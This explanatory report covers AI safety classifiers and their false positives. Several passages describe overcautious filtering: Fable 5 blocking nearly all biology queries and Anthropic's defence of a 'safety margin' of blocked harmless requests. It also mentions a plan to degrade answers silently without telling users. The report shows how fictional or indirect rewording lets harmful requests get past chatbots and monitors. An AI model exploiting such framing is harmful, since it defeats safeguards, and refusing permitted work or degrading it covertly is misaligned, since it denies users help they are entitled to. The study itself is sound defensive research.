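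A topic filter should still send answers to wrapped requests to the reasoner, because a story or lesson plan changes the apparent purpose of the chemistry but usually leaves it recognisable as chemistry. However, the reasoner also has to process ordinary chemistry lessons. OpenAI says the reasoner performs about as well in offline tests as GPT-5.5's did, but it doesn't give a rate of successful attacks per query to compare with Anthropic's.

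OpenAI has also moved away from training the chatbot itself to sort users' intentions into good and bad. With GPT-5, it introduced *safe-completions*, which train the model to make its answer safe. The company's reason was that many requests in biology and cybersecurity are safe to answer in general terms but not in detail. An output classifier has to make the same distinction between general explanation and operational detail.

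By contrast, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, train classifiers to state the user's intent before giving a verdict. Having to write "wants purification steps, presented as a lesson" is meant to make a classifier less likely to be misled by the lesson framing. People wrote one-sentence descriptions of intent for 1,275 requests that had been difficult for an earlier set of classifiers. In the most successful version of the training, the classifier gets no reward for a wrong verdict, and a larger reward for a correct one if its stated intent matches the human description.

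This classifier reached an average F1 of 0.836 on five test sets, compared with 0.818 for one that also stated an intent but was not rewarded for accurate intents. The 8-billion-parameter model behind both scored 0.749 before training. But on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial requests, the reward for accurate intents lowered F1 from 0.871 to 0.863, and two existing guards scored 0.888. The average gain came mostly from other kinds of request.

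Framing can mislead a classifier. Ferrao and colleagues examined 205 mistakes that a simpler version of their classifier made on WildGuardTest. In 69% of them, the classifier labelled a harmful request as safe, often after writing down the cover story as the user's real intent. Further training corrected many of these mistakes, but about 30% of the errors across three test sets remained with every method they tried, and adversarially framed requests were prominent among them.

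People found the task hard too. When two annotators judged the same request, they agreed only moderately on whether it was harmful (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), as one would expect if annotators often can't tell from a request whether someone who claims to be a teacher is one. The study covers only requests, so it doesn't show whether a stated intent would help a classifier judge an answer.

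### What the layer adds to the model's own refusals

A classifier can score well on a test and still prevent little harm. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 90 and answers 10. One monitor flags 88 of the refused requests and 2 of the answered ones, for a recall of 90%. Another flags 42 of the refused requests and 8 of the answered ones, for a recall of 50%. The second monitor prevents four times as many harmful answers, despite its lower recall.

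How many unsafe answers are left for a monitor to catch also depends on the chatbot. In OpenAI's tests with severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 for safe responses without any monitor and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998. If these scores are shares of safe answers, 1,000 such requests would leave about 57 unsafe answers from the older model and 2 from the newer one. Later models can lose such gains. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted the refusal boundaries of two later models for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A separate monitor helps protect against such regressions if it doesn't fail on the same requests.

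Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether it does. He took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and had a language model write blunt, direct and indirect versions of each. The indirect versions could use a fictional frame or an innocent pretext, so they include wrapped requests, but he doesn't report those results separately. Two language models checked that each version still asked for the same thing. He then sampled eight answers to each version from Gemma-4-31B, an openly available chatbot, and counted a request as answered if at least one complied.

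The chatbot answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt form, 71 in their direct form and 340 in their indirect form. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Two automatic graders compared those answers with the original requests and agreed that at least one answer was harmful in 297 of these 344 cases (86%). Two people who checked a sample of 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful. So indirect wording usually got the user the substance of the original request.

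Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of ordinary requests. Four were guard models that read the text, and the other three used the chatbot's activations. Two of those three were trained probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares activations with averages for known harmful and harmless requests. The first two columns cover the indirect versions, and the last covers the 344 requests that the chatbot answered because they were worded more softly.

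| Monitor | Flagged among 307 refused | Flagged among 340 answered | Let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did better on the requests that the chatbot refused than on those it answered. The gap was widest for Llama Guard 3 and barely visible for gpt-oss-safeguard on the indirect versions. But on the direct versions, gpt-oss-safeguard caught refused requests twice as often as answered ones. The four text guards showed broadly the same pattern with a second chatbot, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests.

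Karne argues that the chatbot and the monitors share this weakness because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so softer wording gets past both. To test this in Qwen3Guard, he measured the average change in its activations from indirect to blunt wording, then added that change to the activations for indirect requests without altering their text. The share of these requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a change measured only on harmless requests raised the share to 96%, which suggests that the guard was reacting largely to bluntness itself.

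Probes read a model's internal activations, which Anthropic argues are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. In Karne's experiment, rewording alone lowered the internal signal of harm, and the probes missed more of the 344 requests than three of the four text guards did. His probes were simpler than Anthropic's, however, and were trained on 3,000 general examples, while Anthropic's were trained on a large set of exchanges about one group of weapons.

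More importantly, all seven of Karne's monitors judged only the request. An output or exchange classifier would also have had the answer, which in most of these cases contained the harmful content. His results are therefore a strong argument against relying on request monitors alone, and an indirect one for judging answers. They don't show that an output classifier would have caught the answers, since a softly worded request may also draw a softly worded answer. They also provide little evidence about biological weapons, because the model that rewrote the requests refused to rewrite 29 of them, mostly biological, and Karne dropped those.

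#### Training away the shared weakness

Karne reduced the problem by retraining Qwen3Guard. When he trained it on all three versions of 450 harmful requests, with only ordinary requests as harmless examples, it flagged 98% of the answered indirect requests in a held-out set, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because such wording had appeared only in its harmful training examples. Adding harmless requests in the same three versions cut that to 1.1%, and the classifier still flagged 89% of the answered requests. This directly supports rewriting harmless training examples in the same styles as harmful ones, at least for classifiers of requests.

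Karne tried a more obvious remedy, adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data of a version of the guard trained only on the original harmful requests. The guard's recall on the answered requests fell from 42% to about 4%. The added requests came from a public test of excessive refusals. Most were indirect requests on sensitive subjects, and the guard learned to treat that style as safe.

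#### Do probes and classifiers make different mistakes?

Anthropic found that, on recorded attacks, its probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the scores of the two classifiers. Anthropic chose each pair's weights on the same attacks it used for the comparison, which makes the results look a little better than they should, but weighting the probe and the classifier equally worked almost as well.

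Karne found that combining monitors barely helped. When either monitor in a pair could stop a request, and the pair shared a limit of 1% false positives, the best pair let through 163 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 153. All seven monitors together let through 184. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

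These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Karne's pairs, both monitors missed at most 23 more requests than expected if their misses were independent. Combining monitors failed mainly because each one alone missed so many requests, and because two monitors that can each stop a request need stricter thresholds to stay within the same limit. Averaging scores, as Anthropic does, sometimes worked better. Qwen3Guard and the linear probe let through 245 and 270 requests on their own and 225 when averaged. This gain resembles Anthropic's but is smaller, although averaging the two probes helped about as much. Anthropic's result shows only that a probe and a classifier are less alike than two classifiers, not that they are independent.

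Combining defences that make different mistakes can also increase refusals of harmless requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often seven defences against jailbreaks refused harmless prompts. For 60% of the prompts, at least one defence refused. Independent errors would have produced 81%, so the defences were largely refusing the same prompts. A defence with unusual errors would add refusals of harmless requests that the others let through. When the seven ran together as one system, they refused 83%, because they also affected one another. These rates are far higher than a company could tolerate, and several of the study's comparisons did not hold on a second chatbot that refused much more readily. Averaging should reduce the extra refusals, since a harmless lesson that only the probe flags can still get through if the other classifier rates it safe with enough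 confidence.

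## What false positives cost chemistry teaching

Anthropic's production system flagged only one exchange in 2,000 in its trials, but such a filter could flag a chemistry class's questions much more often because they sound more like harmful ones. The clearest published figures on this are for Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, which the company ran on chemistry questions and general traffic.

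### Refusals in general traffic and in chemistry

In Anthropic's random sample of 5,000 conversations from its chatbot service, Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The rate was 26.05% for chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder collection of graduate-level questions written so that a web search won't easily answer them.

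Anthropic also tested the classifiers on 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry from WildChat, half with one user message and half with several. It selected them from conversations that a language model had labeled as chemistry with at least 99% confidence. Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic.

Suppose 30 students ask ten questions each. The table applies each rate to their 300 questions.

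| Kind of question | Rate | Questions stopped, of 300 | Chance that a student loses at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| General traffic | 0.38% | about 1 | 4% |
| MMLU chemistry | 1.50% | about 5 | 14% |
| Everyday chemistry | 3.4% | about 10 | 29% |
| GPQA chemistry | 26.05% | about 78 | 95% |

The last column is calculated as if every question were equally likely to be blocked. In a real class, the blocks would probably cluster on a few topics, so some students would have several questions blocked and others none.

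The overall refusal rate barely reflects these differences because chemistry is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry, a classifier that blocked a quarter of them would add only 0.25 percentage points to the overall rate.

Anthropic also allowed more false positives for some users than for others. When choosing thresholds, it let the system flag up to 5% of WildChat conversations with a single user message, but add no more than 0.5 points on longer ones. A student who asks just one question falls into the first group.

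#### How well exam questions represent lessons

Few school students ask anything as hard as a GPQA question, so 26% is too pessimistic for a school. It may be more accurate for a university course in synthetic chemistry. The MMLU figure could be too optimistic for some lessons, because a general chemistry exam has few questions on poisons, explosives or industrial accidents, and a teacher may choose those subjects to hold a class's attention.

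Exam questions are also complete and list the possible answers, whereas a student asks half a question, gets an explanation, and then asks what would happen if the temperature were higher. Each follow-up is another chance for the classifier to flag the lesson wrongly, but the earlier messages may also make it clearer that the conversation is a lesson.

The everyday conversations are a better match in form, but WildChat's users are members of the public and not necessarily students. Anthropic describes the conversations as benign, but the selection it explains in detail was by topic, so a few of the blocked ones may have been harmful. The company had also used WildChat to set the thresholds, so the 3.4% could be slightly lower than it would be on fresh data. The 3.4% is still the most useful of the four figures for estimating what an ordinary class would have experienced.

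### What the traffic figures measure

Anthropic has published seven refusal rates on real traffic for successive systems, the first three in its 2025 paper and the other four in its 2026 paper.

| System | Rate | What the rate is |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved classifiers, applied to the prototype's rules | 1.74% | False positive rate on Claude.ai traffic |
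| Chemical-weapons classifiers | 0.38 points | Increase over the unguarded model, in 5,000 conversations |
| Separate input and output classifiers, newer version | 0.073% | Share refused in the first week of use |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Share refused in the first week of use |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | Share refused in the first week of use |
| Production system with a probe | 0.050% | Share flagged in a month of trials on live traffic |

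Only some of the rows in this column are comparable, so it doesn't show one long improvement. The fall from 44% to 1.74% is real progress, since both systems covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chemical-weapons classifiers had a narrower scope, which by itself should lower their rate.

Anthropic compares the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the year before. But Anthropic's newer version of the old design, with separate input and output classifiers, refused only 0.073%, even though its rules covered all four kinds of weapon. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the exchange classifier or the probe, perhaps better training data, different thresholds or a different way of counting. The production system also flags more than the two designs before it. Anthropic accepted this because the system needs much less computation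 and, on thin evidence, allows fewer successful attacks.

A refusal rate includes justified refusals, so it can be higher than the false positive rate. The difference hardly matters at a refusal rate of 44%, when nearly all the refused users must have been innocent, but it could matter at 0.05%.

None of the four rates from 2026 is specific to chemistry. If chemistry questions were again blocked at nine times the average rate, the production system would stop about 0.45% of them, or one or two of the class's 300. That would be easily tolerable. But the ratio comes from an older system, so applying it here is a guess, and the probe is known to flag harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier does.

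### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. These numbers are assumptions, and the second is roughly the best rate that Anthropic has reported. The classifier produces

0.95 × 100 = 95 correct flags, and

0.0005 × 999,900 ≈ 500 false ones.

Only 95 of the 595 flags are correct, or 16%. In general, if *b* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

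precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

When *b* is tiny, precision depends mostly on the ratio of *b* to *f*. With 1,000 harmful exchanges in the million instead of 100, precision would rise to 66%. With the original 100 and a false positive rate of 0.38%, it would fall to about 2%. Nobody knows the true value of *b*. Even the companies can only estimate it, because they don't see the harmful exchanges their filters miss.

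Five false flags for each correct one may be acceptable if the classifier stops help with chemical weapons. But the false flags could fall mostly on one group of people, who would then disagree. Suppose 10,000 of the million exchanges are chemistry lessons, and 300 of the 500 false flags fall on them. The false positive rate is then 3% for chemistry lessons and about 0.02% for all other exchanges.

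An operator that enforces its rules by counting flags per account will mistake teachers for attackers if it doesn't allow for the subject they teach. For the average user, 100 harmless messages would produce an expected 0.05 false flags, so three flags on one account would look like strong evidence of misuse. But a chemistry teacher with a 3% false positive rate would average three flags per 100 messages just by doing her job. Her flags aren't independent evidence, because the subject she teaches causes all of them.

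### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In the summer of 2026, a much broader filter made this problem visible to ordinary users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's August post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), acknowledges that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

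When a classifier fires, the system passes the request to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a *fallback*, so a blocked request can still be answered. The fallback was first Claude Opus 4.8 and is now Opus 5 for biology.

The day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a fallback. The same question got a normal answer by the time of publication, according to the newsletter's article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June because of a US export-control order, and complaints resumed when Fable 5 returned on 1 July. NDTV Profit (2026) collected screenshots in which the system flagged questions about mitochondria, how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and the top unanswered questions in cancer research. The notice to users described the safeguards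 as "intentionally broad right now" and said they might flag safe, routine work.

Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's early data, an average of fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback, but that nobody had verified the figure independently. The average could be this low even with a nearly total block on biology. If 4% of sessions touched on biology and all of them, but no others, triggered a fallback, the average would be 4%. We also can't compare the figure directly with the earlier system's 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and the Fable 5 safeguards also cover cybersecurity.

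#### A small test by subject

The unsigned web page *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports an early test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the first 15 MMLU questions in each of eight subjects. The tester told both models to reply with one letter only. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's safeguards, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
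| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The safeguards blocked 43 of 120 questions overall, or 36%, but that rate mostly reflects which subjects the tester chose. All 43 were among the 60 questions in the four life-science and chemistry subjects, where the block rate was 72%. The blocked chemistry questions included one on infrared spectroscopy and one on how many phases a mixture can have at equilibrium, neither of which has anything to do with weapons.

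The page emphasizes that high-school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions. That comparison rests on four virology questions that got through, and if both subjects had the same underlying rate, all four would fall in virology about one time in 20. The questions were also not selected at random, and the tester used Anthropic's coding tool, which may behave differently from the chatbot. Still, bad luck can't plausibly explain 15 blocks out of 15 in a subject where almost nothing should be blocked. The chemistry result contrasts just as sharply with the 2025 classifiers, which flagged 1.50% of questions from the same collection.

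#### The request or the answer?

Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as detecting both when a user asks the model for a safeguarded biology task and when the model produces a harmful output. It doesn't say how many fallbacks each type of detection caused.

For the basic questions, the request was almost certainly the trigger, because an answer of just the letter B contains no biology. A classifier might have read reasoning that came before the letter, but reasoning about giraffes and natural selection is no more dangerous than the question. The notice that NDTV Profit quotes also reads that the safeguards flagged "this message". Longer answers could have triggered flags too, but there is no published evidence either way.

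So the episode shows what happens when an operator defines its rules by subject and enforces them on requests, and it provides little evidence about the accuracy of output classifiers. Anthropic chose to block nearly the whole field, whereas HaloGuard's early guard had accidentally learned to classify the request. A filter that assessed only the substance of answers would have had no basis for blocking an account of how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly.

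#### The August update and Fable 5.1

On 7 August, Anthropic announced new classifiers. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifiers. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The company expected the biggest difference on everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, and on learning biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

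Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has the same biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that they fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine than the launch version did. The August figure for the same improvement covers all biology fallbacks, including those that Anthropic still wants. Requests about life sciences research and development still go to the Opus models.

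Neither statement gives the remaining false-positive rate. If the launch classifier had stopped all of a class's 300 biology questions, as the small test suggests it might have, an 85% cut would still leave 45 stopped. If it had stopped 60, the same cut would leave 9. A teacher deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know the remaining rate, but Anthropic has published only the percentage cut.

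A chemistry teacher might ask why a class of toxic compounds is so dangerous to the body. Her question is elementary, but it is also about toxicology, so the classifier may keep it from reaching Fable 5. The outcome depends on which of these two features the classifier has learned to give more weight.

### The case for broad filters

Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift in biology, meaning capabilities he could not find elsewhere, and that it outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks. It argues that a miss could therefore be catastrophic, while a false positive gives someone a slightly worse answer.

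It adds that harmful and beneficial work can look the same. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone who wants to do harm can present their work as ordinary research.

There is some evidence that people try to get help with biological weapons. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, summarises five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026. In one, a user with ties to a military research institute asked for a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible, and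 the biology classifiers flagged the request. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence says that such users rarely ask for a weapon outright.

Anthropic also defends blocking requests that it knows are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which is about cybersecurity, calls these requests a *safety margin* and says that Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin makes small jailbreaks less serious, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material and would need a much stronger method to reach anything dangerous.

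Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, which would have kept the model from everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

### The case against them

The simplest objection is that the safeguards block material found in textbooks. It is strongest for school biology, since explaining mitochondria doesn't help anyone cause harm. Many of the users quoted by NDTV Profit made this point and were surprised that the system treated common school subjects as sensitive. Derya Unutmaz, a physician who had asked about open questions in cancer research, called the safeguards nonsense and said he would waste no more time with the model.

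False positives also make it hard to plan a lesson around a chatbot, because the teacher needs to know beforehand that it will work for every student. The unsigned test's author concludes that its false positive rates make tutoring and coursework help in these subjects largely unusable. A student who learns that a safety system has flagged his homework question may also think he has done something wrong, and he is badly placed to judge that the system made the mistake.

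False positives hinder researchers more, since their work needs the detail that the filters target. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes the company's approach as conservative and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

These complaints are mostly anecdotes. People post screenshots of absurd refusals but not of normal answers, and none of the critics measured what a class or a laboratory lost. The developers' evidence is also limited, because the cases in the threat report concern advanced work on dangerous viruses and toxins by people with scientific training. Those cases support blocking requests of that kind, but they don't justify blocking high-school biology.

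The safety-margin argument has the same limit. A margin is useful when the harmless requests it blocks are close to harmful ones, because answering them could bring an attacker near his goal. A question about caterpillars is nowhere near a weapon, and it was blocked because the launch classifier could not distinguish the two well enough. If the August update works as Anthropic says, a better classifier can. That leaves only the argument from timing for blocking elementary biology, which is a reasonable argument for two months of poor service in one field but not for leaving the problem unfixed.

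### Rules written for schools

A school that uses a guard model with its default rules may also have the opposite problem. *EduZone* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots and guards handle risky requests hidden in schoolwork, from the first years of school to the last. It combined 13 ways in which students and teachers use chatbots, such as solving problems or preparing lessons, with curriculum topics and 28 types of risk. The risks include conventional ones, such as self-harm and illegal activity, and ones particular to education, such as ghostwriting, leaking exams and unfair grading.

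Three language models voted to remove implausible combinations, which left 2,639 scenarios. One of the three, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then wrote a request for each scenario, hiding the risky aim inside a normal school task, so these are wrapped requests. In the hardest setting, the model playing the user adapted each message to the chatbot's last reply for up to five turns.

Park and colleagues tested ten chatbots and sorted their answers into four levels: refusal, safe help, risky help with a warning, and risky help without one. The chatbots did worse on risks particular to education than on conventional ones, and worse in adaptive conversations than in single requests. Existing defences were also generally better at stopping conventional harms, but adding the education-specific categories to a guard's rules improved its protection.

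That isn't surprising, as nothing in a well-written essay would lead a guard to block it unless somebody tells the guard that the user plans to hand it in. The result supports letting each operator supply its own rules. It is much less informative about false positives, because attack success counts only the requests a guard wrongly lets through. Every request in the set has a risky aim, so a guard that blocked all schoolwork would get a perfect score.

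Education-specific rules could easily produce false positives of their own. A teacher who wants a model essay for the class to criticise sends nearly the same request as a student who wants one to copy. A test of how often a guard adapted for education misclassifies such requests would have to pair each risky scenario with an honest one on the same topic, as the better tests of chemistry filters already do.

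Gemini 3.5 Flash voted on the scenarios, wrote the requests and graded the answers, and it was also one of the ten chatbots tested, which is another reason for caution. However, its grades agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 200 answers (a kappa of about 0.82).

On the four-level scale, Park and colleagues rank refusal as the safest response but note that it offers limited help, and they prefer a safe answer that gives the student something to work with. A chatbot can write such an answer, but a filter on its output can only pass or block the text. Every false positive therefore deprives the student of useful help, unless something else responds in its place.

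### Remedies

Listing what is permitted is the remedy with the best evidence. The constitution for Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers lists about 40 kinds of harmless chemistry, from cooking and batteries to fireworks and high-school laboratory procedures. It also lists harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful ones that these classifiers should ignore, such as hacking. When Anthropic removed any one of these three groups from the training data, the classifiers got worse, especially the output classifier. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic also reduced false positives by repeatedly finding harmless topics that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the list and retraining. The August update to Fable 5 applied a similar method to biology.

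A list helps only with the topics its writers thought of. The chemistry entries mostly stop at about the level of a good secondary school, which may be one reason why the classifiers did well on MMLU but poorly on GPQA. Adding more advanced entries is harder because advanced harmless chemistry is more similar to forbidden chemistry. The HaloGuard team found, when it relabelled borderline answers as safe, that adding permitted examples without matching forbidden ones can make a classifier miss whole topics.

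Anthropic attributes the GPQA result to the classifier's limited grasp of difficult chemistry and expects larger models to do better. In its tests, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions from both collections at the same level of robustness. But that level was only 20%, far below what a working system needs, so the trend may not hold in practice. The running cost of a larger classifier has become less of an obstacle, because a cascade uses it on only a small share of exchanges.

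Fallback to a second model reduces the harm of each mistake, not the number of mistakes. For a question about mitochondria, an answer from Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as one from Fable 5, so the student loses very little. In the small test, Opus 4.8 answered every question that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. But fallback requires a second model that is good enough to teach with and too weak to be dangerous, which a company may not always have. It also has to work everywhere the main model is used. In the coding tool, the tester got an error message instead of an answer, and he warns that one such error can halt a longer automated task.

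A less obvious drawback of a fallback is that it makes a very broad filter easier to tolerate, because it annoys people less than a refusal. Anthropic could hardly have launched a chatbot that refused to discuss almost all of biology. The fallback made it possible to launch one with a filter that broad, and presumably reduced the pressure to fix the classifier.

Users also need to know when a fallback happens. Anthropic originally planned to degrade Fable 5's answers without telling the user when a request seemed aimed at developing rival AI models. Understanding AI reports that critics attacked the secrecy in particular, and that within about a day the company replaced the plan with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The dispute concerned AI development, but the same reasoning applies to a chemistry teacher. If the system gave her a worse explanation without telling her, she wouldn't know to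 correct it or look elsewhere.

Verified access suits professionals. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers vetted scientists models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants for Mythos 5.1 in partnership with the US government, and for now only a set of US organisations can use that model. OpenAI's programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and the company reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access. A school has no such controls to show, and its students don't need them, because they are asking for general explanation that the ordinary rules already permit. Operators shouldn't count verification as a remedy for students who are wrongly refused, since it only helps researchers.

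An appeals process would help anyone the filter blocks by mistake, whatever their job. None of Anthropic's posts about Fable 5 describes a formal process for appealing a single blocked question, although the company asks users for feedback. A decision the next day would come too late for a class that ends in 20 minutes, but it could clear the flag from a teacher's account and give the developer a correctly labelled example of the kind its classifier handles worst. Reviewing appeals would be manageable at current rates. In the base-rate example, a million exchanges produce 595 flags, and a reviewer who spent three minutes on each would need about 30 hours. At the 2025 rate of 0.38%, the review would take nearly 200 hours. Reviewers would have to read private conversations, so users should be free to choose whether to appeal. Reviewers should also reveal as little as possible about why the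 filter fired, because attackers can appeal too.

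## What false positives cost fiction and role-play

The filters that interrupt chemistry lessons are meant to block dangerous information. Fiction writers encounter these filters too, but they also face rules that restrict scenes of violence, cruelty or sex because of their possible effect on the reader.

### Harm by information and harm by depiction

A procedure for making a poison causes harm outside the story when someone follows it. A torture scene may disturb readers or make cruelty look attractive, but it needn't teach them anything they could use. A filter for dangerous information therefore doesn't need to flag blood, threats or murder. Disturbing scenes need separate rules that depend on who is reading. Many adults enjoy thrillers that would be unsuitable for a 13-year-old, whereas working steps for a nerve agent are dangerous whatever the reader's age.

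OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the written rules for how its models should behave, treats information and depiction separately. Detailed, actionable steps for harmful activities are "restricted" content, which the model may not write even for artistic or historical purposes. Erotica and extreme gore are "sensitive" content, which the model may write in artistic, scientific and other suitable contexts. Sexual content involving minors is prohibited everywhere, including in fiction, so rules about depiction can be absolute too.

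The ban on restricted content has one exception, which helps novelists. A writer who pastes in her own scene can have the model translate it or correct its grammar even if it contains restricted detail, because she already has that detail. The model may not add missing steps or correct wrong ones.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states the general aim that people should be able to create "without arbitrary restrictions", but detailed instructions for a bomb stay off limits. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announces separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

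The table applies the distinction to five scenes.

| Scene | Filter for usable information | Filter for depiction |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoner explains why she hates her husband | Allow | Allow for most audiences |
| A chemist works through the night, with fumes and fear but no method | Allow | Allow |
| The same night's work, with the working steps | **Block** | Allow |
| A graphic torture scene | Allow | Depends on the audience |
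| A villain wins over a crowd with a persuasive speech | Allow | Depends on the policy |

A scene about a poisoner's motive should be easy for a classifier to allow, because it concerns resentment or money and shares little with a dangerous answer except the word "poison". A filter tuned to violence would allow a laboratory scene with working steps if the scene contains no violence, and a filter for dangerous information should allow a torture scene that gives no usable instructions. If an operator combines both harms in a single score, a writer whose scene is blocked can't tell which rule it broke.

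A persuasive villain's speech is harder to classify. It gives no instructions, but a reader could copy a good recruiting speech from a novel and use it. OpenAI bars content that praises or aids violent extremist agendas and permits critical or factual discussion in contexts such as news, history and education, but it doesn't name fiction among them. A sensible test is whether the speech would still persuade people outside the book. If it depends on the hero's dead brother and an invented war, it is of little use to a recruiter, however moving it is in the scene. A recruiter could use it as a pamphlet if it promotes a real movement and is addressed to nobody in particular.

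Role-play complicates depiction further because the user is one of the characters. When a villain in companion role-play calls someone worthless, the insult reaches a real person instead of a fictional one, as it would in a novel. That person may be lonely or 14 years old, and may talk to the same character for months. OpenAI forbids its models to encourage self-harm, and asks for a supportive response when context strongly suggests a risk that the user hasn't stated. The possible harm to the user is a good reason for stricter depiction rules in a companion app than in a writing tool, but it doesn't affect the rules about information.

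### What a story loses without the method

A scene of a chemist at work rarely needs correct quantities, but the case for accuracy is stronger in fiction about work itself. Much of the pleasure of a heist novel or a technical thriller comes from watching skilled people solve real problems, and readers who know the trade notice when the writer is bluffing. The step a chemist checks twice can reveal more about her than a page of reflection. Real constraints also create plot, as when a process takes three days and a character has to explain the smell to the neighbours.

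Vagueness can spoil a moral point. A novelist writing about the staff of a weapons programme may want to show that the work was orderly and rather dull, and that decent people got used to it. Replacing realistic details with bubbling flasks and sinister vapours would make the work seem exotic.

Most of the scene still works with less detail. The writer needs to know that the work is slow and easy to ruin, that everyone dreads one stage of it, and what the building smells like afterwards. She can invent the rest. But she can't claim that the scene is accurate, which matters in documentary fiction, and she loses the ideas that might have come from working through the real details.

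False positives do little harm to fiction and role-play in scenes about weapons of mass destruction, but a lot of harm in scenes about lock-picking or forgery, because whole genres depend on such crimes.

### Why classifiers find fiction difficult

Fiction often uses alarming words harmlessly, as when characters kill time, die of shame or murder a song. Troy_Bradley complains in *I dislike the recent censorship*, on OpenAI's user forum, that a model kept declining to write "scenes with graphic content" even after being told that "bloody" was British slang. *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for models that handle images, records another refusal. When asked for a five-sentence story about a doctor and a nurse, based on a photograph, Llama 3.2 replied that it couldn't create sexually explicit content. Both cases are anecdotes, and the MMDT refusal came from an older chatbot, not from a separate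 filter.

A classifier also has to distinguish an author's opinions from a character's. A novelist may expose a bigot by giving him a monologue in the same words a real bigot would use. Often the difference only becomes clear later, when another character answers him or the plot proves him wrong, but a streaming classifier has to classify the monologue before that text exists. A filter for depiction therefore often has good reason to wait, while a filter for harmful information can reasonably act mid-scene, because no later chapter makes a working procedure harmless.

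HaloGuard 2.0's policy avoids part of this difficulty. Lenin and colleagues count a rude answer as safe if it gives no harmful uplift, so a villain's insults alone are no reason to block a response.

Long role-play is also hard to classify because the story can drift far from where it started. A classifier that processes only the latest reply may lack the context to show that "again, but slower" refers to a piano lesson. One that processes the whole conversation may give a harmless reply a high score because the reply follows forty pages of sieges and executions. Lenin and colleagues trained their guard on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, shorter than many chapters, and left scoring whole conversations to future work.

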